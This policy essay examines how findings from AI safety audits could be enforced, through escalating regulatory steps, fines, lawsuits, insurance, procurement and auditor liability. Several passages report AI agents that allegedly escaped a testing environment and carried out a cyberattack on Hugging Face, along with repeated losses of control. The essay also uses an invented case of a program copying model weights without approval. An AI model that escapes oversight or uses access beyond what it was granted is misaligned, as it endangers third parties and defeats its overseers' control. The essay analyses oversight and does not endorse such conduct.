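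When the board of an AI overseer deletes an inspector's finding, it could also disclose the deletion and briefly explain it, without revealing the developer's secrets. Readers could then tell whether audits had improved or the board had changed its mind, which Kramer cannot do with the PCAOB's latest reports.

The overseer should also be free to name an auditor when it brings a case. The PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until a settlement or final decision. The SEC's chief accountant said that firms drag out cases to delay disclosure by several years, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). An auditor will count losing clients several years from now as a smaller loss than losing them next month.

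No existing state law would provide all of this. California will be able to remove auditors from its register, but neither of its audit laws sets up routine repeat checks, and Illinois does not license auditors. In the meantime, donors could pay a university team to repeat parts of the audits that METR and Apollo are doing inside developers, if the developers agreed. The team could not punish anyone, but it could produce a first estimate of how often AI auditors are wrong, which an overseer would need to decide how many checks to repeat.

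## Turning a finding into a correction or a penalty

A developer may ignore an auditor's finding even after an overseer confirms that it is accurate. The researchers who made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest also tested whether more inspections by the regulator would improve compliance. They more than doubled inspections at hundreds of factories, but the factories complied with the law only slightly better.

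### Twice as many inspections

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board can close a polluting plant, cut off its utilities or make it install cleaning equipment, but it has too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules prescribe. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes how researchers gave the board the resources to do so at 481 plants, chosen at random from 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. The other 479 stayed under the usual system. Each plant chosen for extra inspections was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average.

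The board could not choose where the extra inspectors went, which seems to have been the problem. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that the random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose. When the board chose, it inspected half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The researchers estimate that inspections the board assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

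That last figure comes from a simulation that assumes the board was trying to cut pollution as much as it could. The study also doesn't show that the board chose well. The board had poor information about which plants were dirty, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would have reduced emissions.

The case for random backchecks of auditors still holds, because they test whether a report is true. An inspection is meant to make a polluter stop, and it probably does little if the board doesn't intend to punish the plant.

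The formula for a dishonest auditor's expected loss also works for a developer's expected penalty if it includes the chance that the regulator acts on what it finds. Suppose a developer faces a $10 million penalty, the regulator has a 20 per cent chance of discovering a false claim, and it pursues one discovery in 20. The expected penalty is $100,000. Doubling the chance of discovery would raise it to $200,000. Pursuing half of the discoveries instead would raise it to $1 million with no extra inspections.

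A regulator overseeing eight frontier developers can read every audit report and hardly needs to choose which companies to examine, but it still has to choose which findings to pursue. Honest audits could give it the information that Gujarat's board lacked, as long as the developer has not redacted the worst findings.

### Starting with a letter

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures only when a company does not cooperate. They drew the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warnings and fines, and the loss of a licence at the top. Most cases should end near the base, where they take the fewest of the regulator's resources.

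The saving can be large. Suppose auditors of eight developers report 40 false claims in a year. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Cases that reach it | Staff days per case | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for a correction | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Formal notice with a deadline | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Fine | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Court order to stop using or training a model | 1 | 300 | 300 |

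The total is 780 working days, or about a year's work for three and a half people. Seeking a fine in all 40 cases would take 4,000 days, or about a year's work for 18 people.

But developers respond to the letter only because they expect something worse to follow. If they thought the regulator would never impose a fine, perhaps only ten of the 40 would correct the claim after a letter and five more after a notice. The regulator would then have 25 cases left, which would take 2,500 days that it did not have. The more developers ignored their letters, the safer it would be for each of them to do so, and they could work this out.

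The top step also has to be something the government would actually do. California's expert panel recommended in November that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown of an AI system when its developer refuses to contain it. According to CalMatters, the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". But AI companies matter a great deal to California's finances. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped turn a multi-billion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus. A developer might reasonably doubt that the state would order a shutdown over anything short of a disaster. An order to stop one training run, or to withdraw one tool from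 one model, would be a more believable threat because it would do less damage.

Escalation has two other weaknesses. First, it gives a company time, which is acceptable when a log review is late but not when a model is attacking a hospital, so a regulator must be able to start with severe sanctions when a finding is serious enough. Second, friendly early talks can make officials too sympathetic to the company. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to give public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to sue when the regulator would not act.

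Under this system, Northgate, the invented developer whose backup program was copying model weights without approval, would first get a letter. Nobody would need to decide at that stage whether Northgate had been dishonest or careless. The company could close the program's account in an afternoon, correct the sentence on its website and have the auditor check both changes. If the account were still open at the end of the month, the regulator would send a formal notice, then move to the later steps if that failed.

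### Fines under the AI laws

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies to large developers that fail to publish a required document, make a false statement the law prohibits, fail to report an incident or break their own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act lets that state's Attorney General seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

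Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, in about 26 minutes. The EU maximum for the same developer would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. Even for a company just above the $500 million threshold, the Californian maximum is only about the price of a moderate-level audit, so the fine alone would not give a developer enough reason to look for its own false claims.

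The small American fines may still add up, since the $1 million applies to each violation and a framework can contain dozens of promises. If a court finds that a company lied about safety, losing customers could also cost it more than the fines. But a developer deciding whether to delay a profitable release will notice whether the fine equals 26 minutes of revenue or 11 days of it.

Illinois and California both excuse a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. An audit can remove that excuse. Until the auditor reports otherwise, Northgate can honestly say that it believed only 12 people could copy its weights. It can no longer say so if the claim is still on its website a month after the report arrives. In a later court case, the date the developer received the report could therefore matter as much as anything in it.

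Where audits are voluntary, a developer has a reason not to commission one, because it can remain in good faith about its safety claims for longer if it never checks them. Making audits compulsory takes away that choice.

### When a published claim is false

Every American state also has a general law against deceiving consumers, which applies to AI companies. A state can use it without an AI statute or an audit, though an audit can supply evidence that a published claim was untrue. The claim has to be definite, because courts tend to treat phrases like "the best coffee in town" as boasts that nobody relies on. Northgate's lawyers would argue that "robust" is also a boast.

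Florida used its law to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and has sued Sam Altman personally as well as five OpenAI companies. A personal lawsuit may influence a chief executive who would disregard a corporate fine.

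Florida's case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. This is the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

California's main allegation is close to what an auditor of safety claims would test. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only days later,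 when Hugging Face told it. "Constant oversight" is a fairly definite claim, so the state may find it easier to disprove than the "robust monitoring" also mentioned in the complaint.

The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people. That claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said, so it is a useful addition to a law about deception, which alone would make it safest for companies to say less.

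The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But the company itself reported these incidents, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

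OpenAI says California's suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson lists steps the company has taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

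California is seeking a court order for OpenAI to change its practices, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations named, the penalty would total $400,000. But Californian courts can count each misleading message to the public separately. In 2022, an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 a violation. A million violations at $2,500 would come to $2.5 billion for each defendant, so OpenAI could pay far more or far less under this old consumer law than under SB 53.

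The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law also forbids "unlawful" business practices and lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes.

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, some of them voluntary, so other developers may conclude that it is safer to disclose less. That concern is fair, but the state is suing over what OpenAI allegedly promised and failed to do. It also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation, saying OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A state could protect honest disclosure by reducing penalties for companies that report a problem before anyone else finds it and increasing them for companies that withhold records.

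A compulsory audit might have given Bonta's office an independent account of OpenAI's monitoring before the attack and avoided some of the argument over subpoenas. State attorneys general can also share the work. In August, a coalition of them demanded information from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

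Private groups can use California's law too. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want the court to halt further development. This is roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that the groups have no privileged access to the companies' records. Unlike the Attorney General, they must also show that they lost money or property. A court may be reluctant to freeze a whole industry on the basis of news reports, but an adverse audit would let it order one company to fix a specific problem.

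### What an audit counts for in court

If a company is sued over harm that its AI model caused, California's SB 813 makes an audit under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the lawsuit. Mondaq says the phrase's exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

Suppose criminals use Northgate's chatbot to help them attack a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. If a competent auditor had recently tested the chatbot's protections against hacking requests and found them sound, Northgate would have good evidence that it took reasonable care. An audit of who could copy its model weights would barely help its defence, because nobody stole the weights. If the auditor had warned Northgate that one hacking request in six succeeded, and Northgate had done nothing, the hospital could use the report as evidence of negligence.

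Making an audit conclusive would have been a serious mistake. A developer facing a possible $50 million judgment could have bought immunity from the most lenient auditor on the list for a few hundred thousand dollars. Under the law as passed, the hospital's lawyers can ask who chose the auditor, what it accepted without checking and which systems it never saw. They have a strong incentive to find the weaknesses in a flattering report, and the state does not have to pay them.

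The rule could also make developers more careful about what they let an auditor write down. Some New York employers paid for a bias audit of their hiring software and then declined to publish it, probably for this reason. A developer might have its lawyers commission a private review first, and invite the official auditor only after seeing the results. This could still do some good, since the developer might fix the problems the private review found.

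### Audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) is the nearest working example of compulsory audits for large technology companies. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties, such as assessing the risks its service poses to children and keeping a searchable library of advertisements. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

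In the first reports, which platforms published in late 2024, auditors generally passed the platforms on most duties but gave several of them negative conclusions on others. So the auditors were willing to fail platforms on some duties even though the platforms had chosen and paid them, which many of Gujarat's auditors would not do under the old system. The reports do not show how many other failures the auditors missed.

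A platform that gets anything less than a positive report has a month to set out in writing how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. The platform may remove confidential passages from the public version, but it must send the complete reports to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for the cuts.

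For a frontier developer, this would close a gap in the Illinois Act, under which officials get only the redacted report. A developer that did nothing would miss the deadline, and an official could see that without understanding AI. A written refusal would prevent the company from claiming later that it had overlooked the recommendation.

The Commission has not needed audits to bring its cases. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for misleading users with blue "verified" ticks, keeping a poor advertising library and obstructing researchers' access to data. It had opened the investigation in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audits were published, so the audits cannot have prompted the case, although they might have supplied evidence later.

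On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted binding promises from TikTok to improve its advertising library and did not fine it. TikTok stayed near the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid by offering a correction, while X, which offered none, moved up. The Commission can threaten companies that don't offer corrections because the Act lets it fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover and add daily penalties until they comply.

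The X case took two years, though, even with a regulator far larger than any American state has for AI. Developers replace AI models much sooner than that, so the month allowed for a written response is probably more useful than the eventual fine, provided someone at the regulator reads the response and asks the auditor whether the repair worked.

### Insurers, buyers and directors

Some penalties don't require a regulator. An insurer can ask to see an audit report before it covers a developer against lawsuits, and charge more if the report is bad. If the annual premium rises from $2 million to $5 million because the audit found an unlisted program with access to the model weights, closing that program's account saves the developer $3 million a year.

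A developer that makes false claims also risks losing its insurance, because an insurer can often cancel a policy if the customer misrepresented an important fact when applying for it. Suppose Northgate told its insurer that only 12 people could copy its weights, and a thief later used the backup program's account to steal them. Northgate might then have no cover for the theft. But a developer with enough cash may not need insurance.

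Governments buy AI as well as regulate it. A ministry or a school district could refuse to buy any model without a recent audit, and write the developer's safety claims into the contract. If a claim turned out to be false, the buyer could stop paying. Even a small state that could never win a long court case against a frontier developer can choose another supplier.

American federal contracts have a harsher remedy. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. Employees who know about the deception can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's allegation that it had misled federal agencies about its compliance with their cybersecurity rules. A false claim about the safeguards on a model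 sold to the government could lead to a similar case. The government's threat to buy elsewhere, however, weakens once an agency has built its work around one company's model, or when only two or three companies sell what it needs.

Shareholders can also sue a company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC are both Delaware corporations, according to the Florida Attorney General's complaint. Delaware's courts expect a board to set up a way to learn about the most important risks to the business, and to respond to serious warnings. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over their oversight of the 737 MAX's safety, partly because the board had no committee responsible for it. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

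An adverse audit addressed to the board is the sort of warning that shareholders need as evidence in such a lawsuit. The White House accord asks companies to send auditors' reports to a committee of independent directors. The accord has no penalties, but committee members who ignored a damaging report could expose themselves to liability. Still, shareholders have to show that directors acted in bad faith, which is difficult. They may also not want to sue, because many bought shares hoping the company would grow quickly.

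### The auditor's own liability

An auditor that wrongly approves a developer's safeguards can lose its place on California's register, and under AB 1405 the agency can refer a violation of the law to the Attorney General, Mondaq notes. It is less certain that the people harmed could sue the auditor. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that generally only the client can sue a financial auditor for ordinary negligence. Others need to show fraud, or that the auditor carelessly gave false information that it intended to influence them in particular.

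If courts applied that rule to AI, the developer would be the main party able to sue a careless auditor, but it is also the least likely to complain about an overly favorable report. The hospital in the earlier example would have to prove much more than carelessness. The women with PIP breast implants won in France against the certifier TÜV Rheinland, but only after more than a decade.

There is a good argument for making auditors easier to sue. An auditor that had to pay for some of the harm would spend longer looking for faults and turn down work it wasn't competent to do. Its insurer would also want to know about its methods, which would add to the small number of parties that can judge an AI audit.

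The counter-argument is that liability could drive out auditors when there are already so few. A judgment on the scale of Johnson & Johnson's would bankrupt even METR. The part of a judgment that an auditor can't pay adds no deterrence, but it can still scare a cautious university laboratory out of the field. The remaining auditors would charge more, and might qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could rely on the findings.

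Accounting lost Arthur Andersen this way. A court convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed documents about Enron, a client that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Arthur Andersen stopped auditing listed companies and lost most of its business. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the world's largest companies had four big auditors to choose from instead of five. If there were only three or four capable AI auditors and one closed, some developers might be unable to find an auditor without a conflict of interest.

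A cap on damages for honest mistakes would reduce this danger. German law limits what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence to €16 million, but sets no limit for deliberate or grossly negligent breaches. An AI law could set the cap at, say, ten times the audit fee. An evaluator paid $1 million for an audit would then owe at most $10 million for an honest mistake, and could probably insure against that.

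The cap must not protect an auditor that lies. In the earlier example, the auditor had a $2 million contract to keep, and the overseer had a one in ten chance of exposing a false report. If the auditor's loss were capped at $10 million, its expected loss would be only $1 million, so lying would still pay. Auditors who knowingly sign a false report should therefore face unlimited damages, and the individuals responsible should be banned from the profession. Their honest colleagues could then keep working in the field.

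To judge a mistake, a court also needs to know what the auditor claimed to have checked. AB 1405 already makes a registered auditor list the gaps in its evidence and access. An auditor that wrote "Northgate did not let us see the data centre's permission settings" should not have to pay if those settings turn out to be wrong, but one that left the sentence out to please its client should. The law should also protect auditors when a rich developer sues over an accurate but damaging report. A small evaluator could win such a case and still be ruined by the legal fees, so the developer should have to pay them if it loses.
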